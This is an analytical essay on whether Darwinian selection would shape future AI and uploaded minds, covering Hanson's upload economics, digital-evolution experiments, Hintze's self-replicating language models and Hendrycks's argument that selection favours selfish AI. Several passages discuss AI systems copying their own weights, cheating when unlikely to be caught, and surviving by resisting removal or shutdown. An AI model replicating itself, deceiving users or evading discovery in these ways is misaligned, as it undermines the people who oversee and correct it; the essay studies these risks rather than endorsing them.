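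His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can even start in debt and pay for its own hardware from its earnings. The same offer still makes sense once the copy exists, so copying continues until wages fall to the lowest income she accepts. A few uploads who reason like this are enough to push wages down that far, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up and nobody stops them by force.

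Suppose that clients spend a total of 1,000 units per period on contract law, and that running an upload costs one unit. Ten lawyers earn 100 units each. If none of them would make a copy that earned less than 50, their number stops at 20 and they all stay comfortable. But if one would accept two units, her copies multiply until there are 500 of them, and the lawyers who insist on 50 have no work. The least demanding lawyer sets the profession's wage and supplies nearly all its members. A lawyer who would accept one unit would bring the number to 1,000, less than seven doublings from the original ten.

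Hanson argued that the upload population explosion could stop at a values limit, where hardly any capable upload wants more copies, or at the subsistence limit, where uploads couldn't get by on less. Few people alive today would work for subsistence, so with present values the explosion would stop before reaching that limit. He expected values to change, though, because each fall in wages would select for capable people who like being alive even when life is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

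He expected selection to favour the lineages that earned the highest long-term return on everything they spent, including on training, leisure and new copies, rather than to make the uploads as poor as possible. Lineages reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, while those that copied wildly because they enjoyed the company would grow for a while but later lose out in wealth and numbers. Spending on "frills" that don't pay for themselves would disappear.

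None of this requires copying errors. Hanson thought selection on values would be stronger for uploads than for people because a copy inherits its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Atkins doubted there would be selection because copying would be perfect, but Hanson saw perfect copying as one reason to expect it.

In this argument, wages fall but total wealth rises, because all those cheap workers produce things, so not everyone would be poor. Anyone who owned shares in the right firms and made no copies could stop working and still get richer. Hanson writes that they would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Hardware would be scarce for the copies, who have to rent it, but not for its owners.

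The argument is weakest in assuming that copying is cheap and unrestricted. Hanson mentioned that a family of copies might centralise its decisions about copying to keep prices up, as software companies do now. That works if no other family can do the job. He also ended his forecast at the point when human-level AI becomes affordable, because he found it hard to see further. But the mechanism works as long as somebody profits from one more copy, and with AI that may be the program's owner. Such an owner doesn't have to consider whether the copy will find its life worth living, so there is no values limit beyond the owner's own scruples, and only the running cost remains.

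### Hutter's virtual society

Hutter, a computer scientist, asked what would happen to a society of software minds as its supply of computing power changed. He distinguished an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which ever more matter becomes computers of the same quality. The inward explosion ends when the computers are as good as physics allows, and the outward one when no usable matter is left within reach. The outward explosion also threatens everyone who lives outside the computers, because they need that matter too.

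New computing power doesn't necessarily make anyone in such a society better off. If the society uses it to add inhabitants, each one has no more than before. If it instead runs everybody and their surroundings faster, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. This widens the gap that Atkins pointed out, because when minds run twice as fast, a shipment of new hardware that takes a year seems to take two.

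Hutter predicted that the society's inhabitants would soon use up whatever resources exist. Those whose goal is to acquire resources would acquire more and spread, while the others perished. Before long, he expected, the society would consist mainly of minds that want to compete for resources. They would "like" to fight over them, though only the winners would enjoy it, and they would be hostile only when hostility helped them.

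Hutter gave no mechanism for the claim that resources always run out, but Hanson's example of the lawyers provides one. The claim about goals is weaker because, as Christiano argues, patient minds gather hardware whatever their goals. Hutter also allowed an exception for worlds with a single mind, or with a society so tightly controlled that it resembles one.

People value human life partly because it is laborious to replace. If a copy costs almost nothing and a backup from yesterday is always available, he expected individual lives to lose much of their value, and he thought laws against experimenting on minds might never appear. A mind has little bargaining power when there are more minds than places to run them.

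### Memory, attention and niches

List members had argued about scarcity before Atkins and Leitl did. In August 1997, Geoff Smith asked whether it was paranoid to think that the universe would only become more Darwinian after the singularity. Anders Sandberg replied, in *Re: Galaxy brain problem*, that evolution gets nastier as resources get scarcer, and that memory space and attention might run short. But he added that species compete only when they share a niche, so much depends on whether there would be different niches.

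AI replicators would probably have separate niches, since a program that designs bridges and one that settles lawsuits don't compete for customers. But they use the same memory and electricity, and whoever rents out a chip can replace either program with the other. Separate niches may therefore protect programs less than they protect species.

Extra matter doesn't relieve a shortage of attention. If each mind can follow at most 100 others, the average mind can have at most 100 followers, whether there are a thousand minds or a trillion. A mind can have more than that only if another has fewer. If programs needed people's attention to be copied, as songs and jokes do, competition for attention could select among them even on unlimited hardware.

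Sandberg also suggested that the designers of the posthuman world might make resources grow faster than anyone used them. He cited Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which uploads live in a universe that keeps expanding to give them more computing power. Egan's characters can choose the laws of their universe, but in ours the supply can't grow faster than $t^3$ for long, so the designers would also have to control the use of resources.

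### Would a superintelligence stay at home?

Dan Clemmensen argued in 1996, in the thread *Darwinian Extropy*, that a superintelligence might use up its own star system and never leave it. He supposed that it would want to compute as fast as possible until it achieved some breakthrough. Any mass it sent to another star could instead have become computers at home, avoiding the light-speed delay between stars. A fast mind would also have to wait an enormous number of computing cycles before it benefited from sending the mass away. He even suggested that it might turn itself into a neutron star to shorten the distance its signals travel.

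A probe that travels at a tenth of the speed of light takes 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first signal takes another four to come back. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as we do, those 46 years would feel like 46 million. Hanson noted that, similarly, interest rates would seem low to fast uploads and investment would be less attractive.

But Hanson, replying on the list, found the conclusion remarkable, and Leitl agreed with him. Leitl wrote that a self-copying probe is so small that its mass would be a negligible loss to the home system, and that mass and energy stay scarce for as long as computing needs a material carrier. A rough calculation supports them. One payload in Sandberg's *Space races* weighs 30 grams. If launching it takes a million times its mass in fuel and equipment, or 30 tonnes, and it finds a planet as heavy as the Earth to convert, the return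 on those 30 tonnes is 67 doublings. To match that, an investment at home would have to double about every eight months for 46 years, and the home system would run out of matter first.

Clemmensen's superintelligence might still choose not to spread, because distant computers are of little use to a single mind that wants quick answers. But where there are many minds, those that stay at home have no effect on who owns the other stars. Hanson (2003) made this objection to Robert Bradbury, who proposed that advanced life naturally comes to prefer not to spread. Hanson thought Bradbury was projecting his own wishes onto everyone else, and that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

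### The race along the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled who ends up with the stars if some colonists do leave. In his model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A colony at an oasis grows for a while, then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Colonists want different things and make their own decisions. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that no one has reached, so the first to land gets it.

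Let $N$ be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and let $A$ be the number it has to launch for one to survive a trip of length $x$. Let $T$ be the time from one landing to the next. Hanson showed that the colonists at the outermost edge will be those whose strategy solves

$$\max\ \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{N}{A}\ge 1$$

Lineages at the edge of colonization travel as fast as they can without dying out. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, a lineage that left slightly earlier would have fewer survivors but would pull ahead, leaving the slower one behind the edge. At a stable edge, therefore, exactly one seed per colony survives on average.

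For example, suppose that oases are 10 light years apart, a trip takes 20 years, and one seed in 1,000 survives it. Hasty colonists wait 100 years at each oasis, then launch 1,000 seeds. Patient colonists wait 200 years and launch a million. After 2,640 years, the hasty lineage is 220 light years from home and the patient one is 120. The patient lineage may have far more members, but it will need another 2,200 years to reach 220 light years, and by then hasty stragglers may have filled the area.

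In the model, colonists at the frontier use almost all their resources to get further. Tougher seeds are far more valuable than plain ones. If the risk per light year is constant, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Stragglers who keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the wave instead of staying to build anything lasting. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

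In this model, colonists at the frontier are short of matter that supports rapid growth, and they waste the rest. Capturing most of a star's light may take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson used this to explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found no sign of anything intercepting as much as 1 per cent of their light. On this account, a colonisation wave could have passed through long ago without leaving such a sign.

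A weaker version of Clemmensen's idea still holds here. Under Hanson's assumptions, colonists don't launch seeds until growth at home begins to slow, so a superintelligence might stay home for some time before leaving.

Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked in March 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. He also acknowledges that his paper largely ignores slower waves of colonists with different tastes, who could live on what the first wave left behind. The model therefore predicts who arrives first, but not the values of whoever lives there a billion years later.

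Selection at the frontier also needs many generations. If colonists hop 10 light years at a time, crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops, and selection can weed out slower lineages at each one. Sandberg contrasts this with long-range settlement, in which a civilisation sends probes directly to distant galaxies and the whole expansion takes only a few generations. In his simplest race between two groups, the group that starts with more resources sends faster probes to every target and wins them all. Its values then fill the universe because of its initial wealth, much as an early start would decide the outcome in Yudkowsky's universe of identical expanders.

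Leaving early may not help. Sandberg calculates that over a distance of a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving, and the richest would then win. A poorer group would do better to launch early and in secret.

### When scarcity does not lead to selection

Selection can end once everything has been claimed, if owners can hold their resources securely. Sandberg gives a physical reason to expect that they can. An owner who can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn its resources before an invader can take them, so the invader would lose what it used in the attack and gain nothing. This threat deters anyone who wants the resources, but not someone who only wants to get rid of the owner.

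A mind with secure property can keep its matter for ever, but it uses up its energy by thinking. If two minds hold equal stores of fuel and one runs at half the speed, the slower one lasts twice as long. A mind that saves its fuel until the universe is colder can do far more computing with it. So even where theft is impossible, minds that use their fuel slowly or save it could outlast the others, and selection would favour patience rather than the haste it favoured on Hanson's frontier. Saving fuel only helps if nobody can take it in the meantime.

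Voluntary limits on copying are less reliable, because they bind only those who accept them. *The Great Filter* notes that colonists who "choose not to replicate" become outnumbered. How much they lose depends again on whether property is secure. Suppose that two lineages each own half the hardware. One keeps to 1,000 copies, while the other makes a million and lives at subsistence. The second lineage then has 99.9 per cent of the population, but each copy in the first is 1,000 times as rich. Selection has acted, since fitness is measured in copies, but the restrained lineage has kept all its hardware and lost only voting power. Without secure property, or a singleton to enforce the limit on everyone, its crowded neighbours would take its spare hardware first.

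Economic growth can also outpace population growth for a time, as it has for people since the industrial revolution. Hanson thought the economy might soon grow faster than humans can have babies, and that wealth per person would then have to rise until someone invented artificial wombs or raw materials ran out. While the economy grows faster than the population, nobody has to die for lack of resources, but fast copiers still increase their share of the population relative to slow ones.

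Abundance would probably be brief for software, because it would last only while factories built computers faster than programs could copy themselves to fill them. Once the speed of light limits expansion, abundance requires almost complete restraint in reproduction, even though a single program could copy itself in 80 seconds. After 10,000 years of expansion at light speed, the volume within reach takes another 2,600 years to double, and if the population doubled any faster than that, its average member would get poorer.

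## What have experiments with self-copying programs shown?

Since about 1990, biologists and computer scientists have built small simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves until they run out of room. Leitl said that selection follows if replicators copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited, and the builders of most of these worlds designed both conditions in. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when those conditions hold, but much weaker evidence that artificial minds would meet them.

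### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The programs take turns on the processor. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs to make room, mostly old ones and those that have made many errors. On Ray's laptop, the first program's descendants filled the memory in about two minutes. In a later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he called processor time the "energy" of this world and memory its "material". Energy and material are the two things Atkins expected to stay limited after a singularity.

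Ray also supplied the variation. His software flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flipped others at random throughout the memory, and made some instructions give slightly wrong results. He wrote that without mutations at the start of a run, there would be no evolution.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit produced a parasite. Each program measures its length by finding the marker at its end. In one program, the mutation made the marker in front of the copying routine match the end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the routine. These offspring can't copy themselves alone, but Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, so they use a neighbour's copying routine. In runs that favour short programs, they have an advantage over their hosts.

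Programs of 79 instructions that resisted this parasite then appeared, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that could exploit them. Other programs captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some later programs were shorter and could copy themselves only next to others of their kind. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded their groups. So the exploitation that worried the mailing list did evolve, and cooperation evolved too, but only in communities of close relatives.

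Ray ran some trials with the mutation rate set to zero, which made the programs close to Atkins's perfect copiers. When he put programs of 20 different lengths together, only the eight shortest types remained after 30 million instructions. Selection had sorted the types present at the start, as it does with the fast and slow types in the hypothetical data centre. When he added one type of parasite, 16 types (including the parasite) remained after 35 million instructions.

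In the trials with parasites, new types kept appearing even though Ray had switched mutation off, because parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code from one program to another. These trials therefore needed an extra rule that a program's offspring must be identical to it. Where programs can run one another's code, keeping a population unchanged requires protecting the programs from each other as well as a reliable copying mechanism.

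Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Eigen's error threshold may explain this. At one error per 1,000 instructions, about 92 per cent of copies of an 80-instruction program have no errors, compared with about 37 per cent for a 1,000-instruction program.

Ray had also designed Tierra's language so that mutated programs would often still work. He worried that programs evolving on a real computer might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. But he thought this might not happen with ordinary machine code, since almost any random change breaks it.

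### Complex functions and falling mutation rates in Avida

The first parasite needed a single mutation, so it isn't evidence of cumulative adaptation. Avida, a similar simulated world, provides such evidence. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether selection could build a function that needs many instructions working together. Their programs competed for processing energy, and executing each instruction used one unit of it. Variation came from copying errors that changed, inserted or deleted instructions.

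The first program could only copy itself. Programs got extra energy for performing any of nine logic functions on pairs of numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. Performing it multiplied a program's energy supply by 32. No single mutation of the first program could produce even the easiest function.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers studied most closely, it appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. The first program that performed EQU differed from its parent by only one mutation, but the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, and EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it, so this route to EQU required a harmful mutation.

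The experiment shows that copying errors and selection can produce complex functions in software without anybody planning them. However, these functions evolved only if simpler ones were also rewarded with energy, and the researchers had set rewards that rose with difficulty. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once under each of 36 schemes in which one or two of them went unrewarded. But an operator who rewarded programs only for a finished product would provide no intermediate steps. Evolution was also a roundabout way to get EQU, since the researchers could write a 19-instruction program that performs it (although it doesn't copy itself). This agrees with Yudkowsky's view that intelligent designers can take much larger steps than selection.

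EQU could not have evolved without copying errors, yet selection in Avida tends to get rid of them. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) kept populations of 3,600 programs in which each new program replaced a random old one. They first fixed the mutation rate at 15 levels and let evolution run for about 15,000 generations. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per copy ended up the fittest.

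The researchers then made the mutation rate heritable and let it change. It always ended far below the best rate. Populations that began with ten mutations per copy passed through the best rate and continued below it. On average, their final fitness was billions of times lower than that of populations held at the best rate.

The researchers also had two otherwise identical types compete directly, one with the best long-term mutation rate and one that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the type that never mutated drove the other extinct within 40 generations. At 4.6 mutations per copy, fewer than one copy in 100 is exact, and most mutations that have any effect do harm. Errors therefore harm the mutating type at once, and the improvements that would make up for them come too late.

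In Avida, selection itself pushes towards perfect copying, which counts against Leitl's assumption that copying would be imperfect. But accuracy had no drawback for the programs, and Clune and colleagues expect that mutation rates would stay higher if it did.

The result also depends on how long an improvement takes to appear. In a much simpler environment, where mutants had to pass through a few harmful stages before reaching an advantage, exact copiers displaced the mutating type in only two of 250 contests and died out in 238. When one of the mutating programs started with the improvement, the exact copiers never won. So exact copiers do well until a rival finds an improvement. A rival that could redesign itself intelligently, which no program in Avida can do, might find improvements far sooner than random mutation does.

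### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with a "soup" of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten commands. In each round, the software joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it again. While running, a program could overwrite both itself and its partner.

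Space is limited because the number and length of the programs never change, and running time is limited too. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards. Self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They also arose in runs without added mutations, because programs create new variants when they overwrite one another.

Two of these researchers and three new colleagues have since revised the explanation. The 2024 paper had argued that interaction between programs was an effective way to find self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a self-copier as soon as it appears, even if it later dies out. The first appeared after an average of 5 million programs in the soup and 29 million in a series of purely random programs. But when half the bytes in the random programs were valid commands, the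 average fell to 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Interaction was needed only for a self-copier to then spread through the soup.

A probability of one in 29 million corresponds to about 25 bits, so a self-copier this simple can easily arise by chance. How easily one arises depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got similar results with the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, which suggests that machine code is not always as inhospitable as Ray thought. They never saw a self-copier arise in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which the shortest hand-written self-copiers are much longer.

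These experiments make the simplest members of Leitl's imagined ecology of programs plausible wherever programs can write to one another's memory. Operating systems normally prevent this, and a 64-byte program that copies itself is far simpler than a mind.

### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, brings the question closer to present AI. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its weights are the numbers it learns in training. Arend Hintze, who studies digital evolution, compares five ways in which such a model might reproduce:

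| How it reproduces | What the copy inherits | Where differences come from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy |
| Writes out a program that trains the copy | The program | Mistakes in writing it out | Training a small model |
| Copies its weights and alters some | The weights | Random changes that its own code makes | A file copy |
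| Teaches the copy from its own output | A program and part of its knowledge | Mistakes in writing the program out | Days on a graphics processor |
| Copies its weights and trains the copy further | The weights and a body of text | Changes to the text | One further training run |

Other researchers have shown that an AI agent can copy its own weight file. Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces this way does not evolve, because the copy is exact. This is right for the descendants of one model, but selection could still act on a group of different models if some copied their files faster than others.

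Hintze's first experiments use the second method, which follows a plan by the mathematician John von Neumann. In this plan, a self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as text to copy into the offspring. In the simplest version, the description is a 1,791-byte Python program, which Hintze calls the genome. When his software runs the genome, it builds a small language model and trains it on the genome's own text until the model has memorized it. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the new model writes out the genome one byte at a time. It chooses each byte partly by chance, so it sometimes makes copying errors, which are the mutations.

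In a lineage of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mistake in the others was fatal. Hintze then added comments, which are text that Python ignores. One model made a harmless mistake in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

Hintze's experiment also had built-in copying errors. He fixed how randomly the models chose bytes, and his software stopped them from reading one another's files, so none could use the exact copying in the first row of the table. A model could reduce its errors only by memorising its genome better.

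### Selection for copying, and selection for speed

Hintze designed a poor copier to see whether selection would improve copying. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome includes 48 "genes", short sums whose totals set things like the model's size and how fast it learns. A mistake in a gene usually changes the model slightly instead of breaking it.

The population was limited to 100 models. In each generation, every model had 40 trillion arithmetic operations for training itself and producing offspring, and each offspring used one trillion. Hintze's software then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring. A model could therefore gain an advantage by using fewer operations for training, which left more for offspring, or by copying accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

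Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations account for the rise:

| Type | Operations used in training | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6 trillion | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 trillion | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 trillion | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, which ran two genes together and disabled both. The first mutation made the model slightly larger. It also made training require more resources, so its carrier had three fewer offspring than the original, but it had six times as many exact copies. The second mutation made the model learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation carried both mutations.

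This was a single run, and it nearly failed, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models working in generations 1 to 3. Chance strongly affects a population that small, but the differences in the table are so large that selection is a far more likely explanation than chance.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how fast they trained, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined genes hardly trained its model, so it was extremely fast. In generation 17, it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

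This mutant spread because of the rule for choosing parents. Natural selection could not have spread it, because a type that leaves no working copies has a fitness of zero. In Harris's model, people decide which programs get computing power, and they could make a similar mistake if they relied on an easy measurement that missed what mattered.

### What happens to features that selection ignores

Hintze also followed three single lineages in which, at each step, the best of several offspring replaced its parent. The first carried an abridged short story that nothing ever read. Selection favored accurate copying that used few resources, and the resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The story also lost its title and many of its words, shrinking from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, which further reduced the resources needed for copying.

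The second lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

The third lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Only the score counted. The original table was random and handled 47.5 per cent of the trials correctly. At step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor, the lineage had a table that handled them all correctly.

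It got there so quickly because its genome trained each model to be uncertain about only those 64 letters. Offspring differed from their parents in about four of the letters, and 16 out of 20 were otherwise identical to them. This combines the accurate copying that a complicated program needs with the errors that supply new variants. Hintze used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to write his genomes, and this one included the arrangement from the start, so it did not arise through selection. Selection also didn't preserve it perfectly. By step 97, errors had damaged the part of the genome that varied the letters, and it could no longer produce three of the 12 letters it was supposed to use.

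A postbiological mind's goals might drift as the story did if they made no difference to how many copies the mind left. But the story decayed because the models had to reproduce it from memory. Checking each copy with a checksum and replacing damaged ones from a spare would have kept it intact indefinitely.

### Twelve populations that switched mutation off

In the third method, the weights are the genome. Each model writes a program that loads the model's own weights, changes a few of them at random and saves the result as a child. The program also contains a table for the block game, and models with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Each population has 100 places, and each model has 10,761 weights.

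Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. At the lowest, about one child in 31 differed from its parent. The models did not learn the game well at any of the four mutation rates. Their scores rose from 50 per cent to averages between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled. Most changes that had any effect damaged the code for copying, and at the highest rate most populations died out because this damage built up faster than selection could remove it.

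Twelve populations at the highest rate survived in another way, which arose independently in each. In nearly all their working models, a change in the weights had put a comment symbol into the line of code that altered the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after that symbol, so the programs kept copying the weights but no longer changed them. These programs then took over because none of their children were broken. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

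Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out.

Atkins had imagined perfect copying as something that minds might choose. Here, selection produced it in programs that can't choose anything, and selection then had nothing left to act on. This is the best experimental support for her side, but mutation was easy to turn off because a single line of code produced all of it. Errors caused by faulty hardware can't be turned off this way, although majority votes and checksums can make them very rare.

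The frozen populations also never competed with outside programs. Their scores stayed well below the perfect score that Hintze's other lineage reached in 107 steps. If a population had to compete with programs that kept improving, freezing early could drive it extinct, just as exact copiers lost in Avida when a rival already had an improvement.

### The cost of teaching a child

All these models encode little beyond their own genome. Hintze therefore also tested whether a real language model could reproduce by teaching. He used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest general-purpose models, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took around 10^23 operations, far beyond the means of a small research group.

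The parent writes a large amount of text. A new model with random weights then memorises the genome and learns to predict each next token with the same probabilities as the parent. The parent was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze had to train it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote a genome for itself had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the parent.

The genome was much easier to pass on than knowledge. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child wrote out worked, and many were exact. After 2 billion tokens, the child had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent and the parent scored 55, the child would score about 35. The child kept a larger share of the facts its parent had the highest confidence in than of other facts.

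Training a child of this quality takes about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a powerful consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge, but would take 10 to 16 days to train. Training a population of 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. More training might not improve the test results much, since his best-fitting curve levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's advantage, although a straight line that keeps rising fits the data as well.

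Hintze measured only one generation in this way, and expects each further one to lose more. Faster hardware would speed up both teaching and copying the weight file. If each weight takes up two bytes, the file could cross a link of 100 gigabits per second in about a tenth of a second. A model that could copy its file would therefore make well over a million perfect copies in the time it takes to teach one imperfect copy. Unless something prevents file copying, selection would strongly favour it over teaching, so copying would be exact, as Atkins expected.

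### Copies that learn, and replicators that plan

Hintze did not test the last method, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy further on text that the model has inherited and varied. He considers this the remaining possibility for large models because it preserves almost all of the parent's knowledge and still produces differences. He would call it "Lamarckian self-modification" instead of Darwinian evolution, since the copies would inherit what their parents had acquired. But Lewontin's conditions don't require differences to arise in any particular way. Natural selection would act on such lineages if they passed on their differences and those differences led some to leave more copies.

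A capable model might also choose the text to achieve a goal. That would be directed variation, which none of these experiments includes. Their programs vary by chance, through flipped bits, overwritten code or badly chosen bytes. The programs can't notice that a rival has a better method and adopt it, predict that a change will harm their descendants, or agree with their neighbours to stop copying. The experiments therefore can't test the argument that minds able to redesign themselves would all adopt the best method, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

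The experimenters also decided which resources were scarce and which behaviors earned more copies, and the programs had no way to obtain more hardware or rewrite the rules. The traits they evolved were useful only inside their simulations. Hintze warns that replicators needing little computing power could still be dangerous if someone selected them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

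His paper ends with a note asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve. One reason he gives is that, after enough generations under selection, the model's descendants would no longer be the same model. The request makes sense only for a replicator that can foresee this and decide against it, and nobody has yet experimented with such a replicator.

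## Does reasoning from biology carry over to the AI systems people build?

The builders of Tierra and Avida wrote the rules that made their programs vary, inherit and compete. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the AI industry meets the same conditions without anyone designing it to, and that the most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish. His main critics accept that selection acts on AI systems in some sense, but they doubt that selection through human choices would produce the traits that natural selection produced in lions and parasites.

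### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI development. He expects AI systems to vary because people want different things from them. An army and an advertising firm, for example, will each adapt a general model to its own purposes. Variety is also useful because a group of different models usually makes fewer mistakes than any one of them. He thinks a variety of systems is more likely than a single all-powerful AI that escapes from a laboratory before others exist.

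He calls inheritance "retention" and counts any similarity as enough. Copying a file qualifies, and so does building a new version on an old one or imitating another system's behaviour. Even a model that engineers train from scratch inherits something, because they reuse data, training methods and network designs. Any similarity is indeed enough for selection to occur, but selection can accumulate improvements only if the resemblance is close, which is why corporations hardly evolve. A successor trained from scratch may resemble its predecessor in hundreds of ways and still lose whatever made the predecessor popular.

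Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it spreads. Useful AIs spread because people adopt them, but people also adopt AIs that only seem useful, for instance because they tell users what they want to hear. An AI may also last because it is hard to remove. An office's owner will get rid of a program that is easy to switch off much sooner than one involved in everything the office does.

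He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Male lions, similarly, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. They don't intend to spread their genes, but they behave as if they did. An AI that takes over someone's job is selfish in this sense, and so are AIs that help one another but not people. The definition also covers a popular spreadsheet that replaces a clerk. The prediction that selfish AIs will spread is therefore alarming only when combined with the further claim that the survivors will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

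Hendrycks argues that an AI with fewer scruples has more options. An AI told never to break the law must sometimes pass up a profitable crime, so it will do worse than one told not to get caught. How much worse depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that cheating raises a system's growth by 5 per cent per period, and that users delete any copy they catch. If they catch copies one by one, cheating systems still outgrow honest ones as long as users catch fewer than about 4.8 per cent of them per period. But copies of a model share its faults, so one discovery may lead its maker to withdraw them all. If the chance of that is 1 per cent per period, a cheating type that starts with 1 per cent of the market has only about a 15 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent before its maker withdraws it. The argument therefore works best for AIs that can tell when they are safe from discovery.

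Hendrycks writes that natural selection is assured because the basic conditions for it hold, and that only its intensity is uncertain. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones and if companies or countries compete fiercely. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument lacked a model. The objection is fair, because we can't determine from a list of conditions whether selection for deception would outweigh selection against it. Harris's model of self-designing programs partly answers the objection, although its outcome depends on how people allocate computing power.

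People allocate computing power today, which could be called artificial selection, like cattle breeding. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he doesn't distinguish between artificial and natural selection. He argues that a company that picks the most competitive AI is making the choice its rivals force on it, whatever it would prefer. He sees its staff as carrying out what competition requires, so that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He also cites the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who writes that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

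### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticize Hendrycks's argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Their framework also comes from Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book describes an abstract "Darwinian space" in which a population's position shows how closely it resembles textbook cases of natural selection.

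One dimension is copy fidelity, which is high but not perfect in a textbook case. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. If small changes in design usually cause small changes in fitness, selection can improve a design step by step. On a rugged landscape, most designs close to a good one are bad, so gradual improvement soon gets stuck. A third dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or circumstances. A fourth is reproductive specialisation, as in animals, whose eggs and sperm pass on genes while the rest of the body does not.

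Boudry and Friederich add the route by which traits travel and the role of intelligence. Today's AI industry would fit into this space roughly as follows:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copy fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Exact copies of a model, but large changes between versions |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth enough to improve by small steps | Engineers can jump between distant designs |
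| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own features | Also its owner's budget, prices and reputation |
| Reproductive specialisation | Some cells reproduce and the rest don't | Stored weights pass on, and most running copies leave nothing behind |
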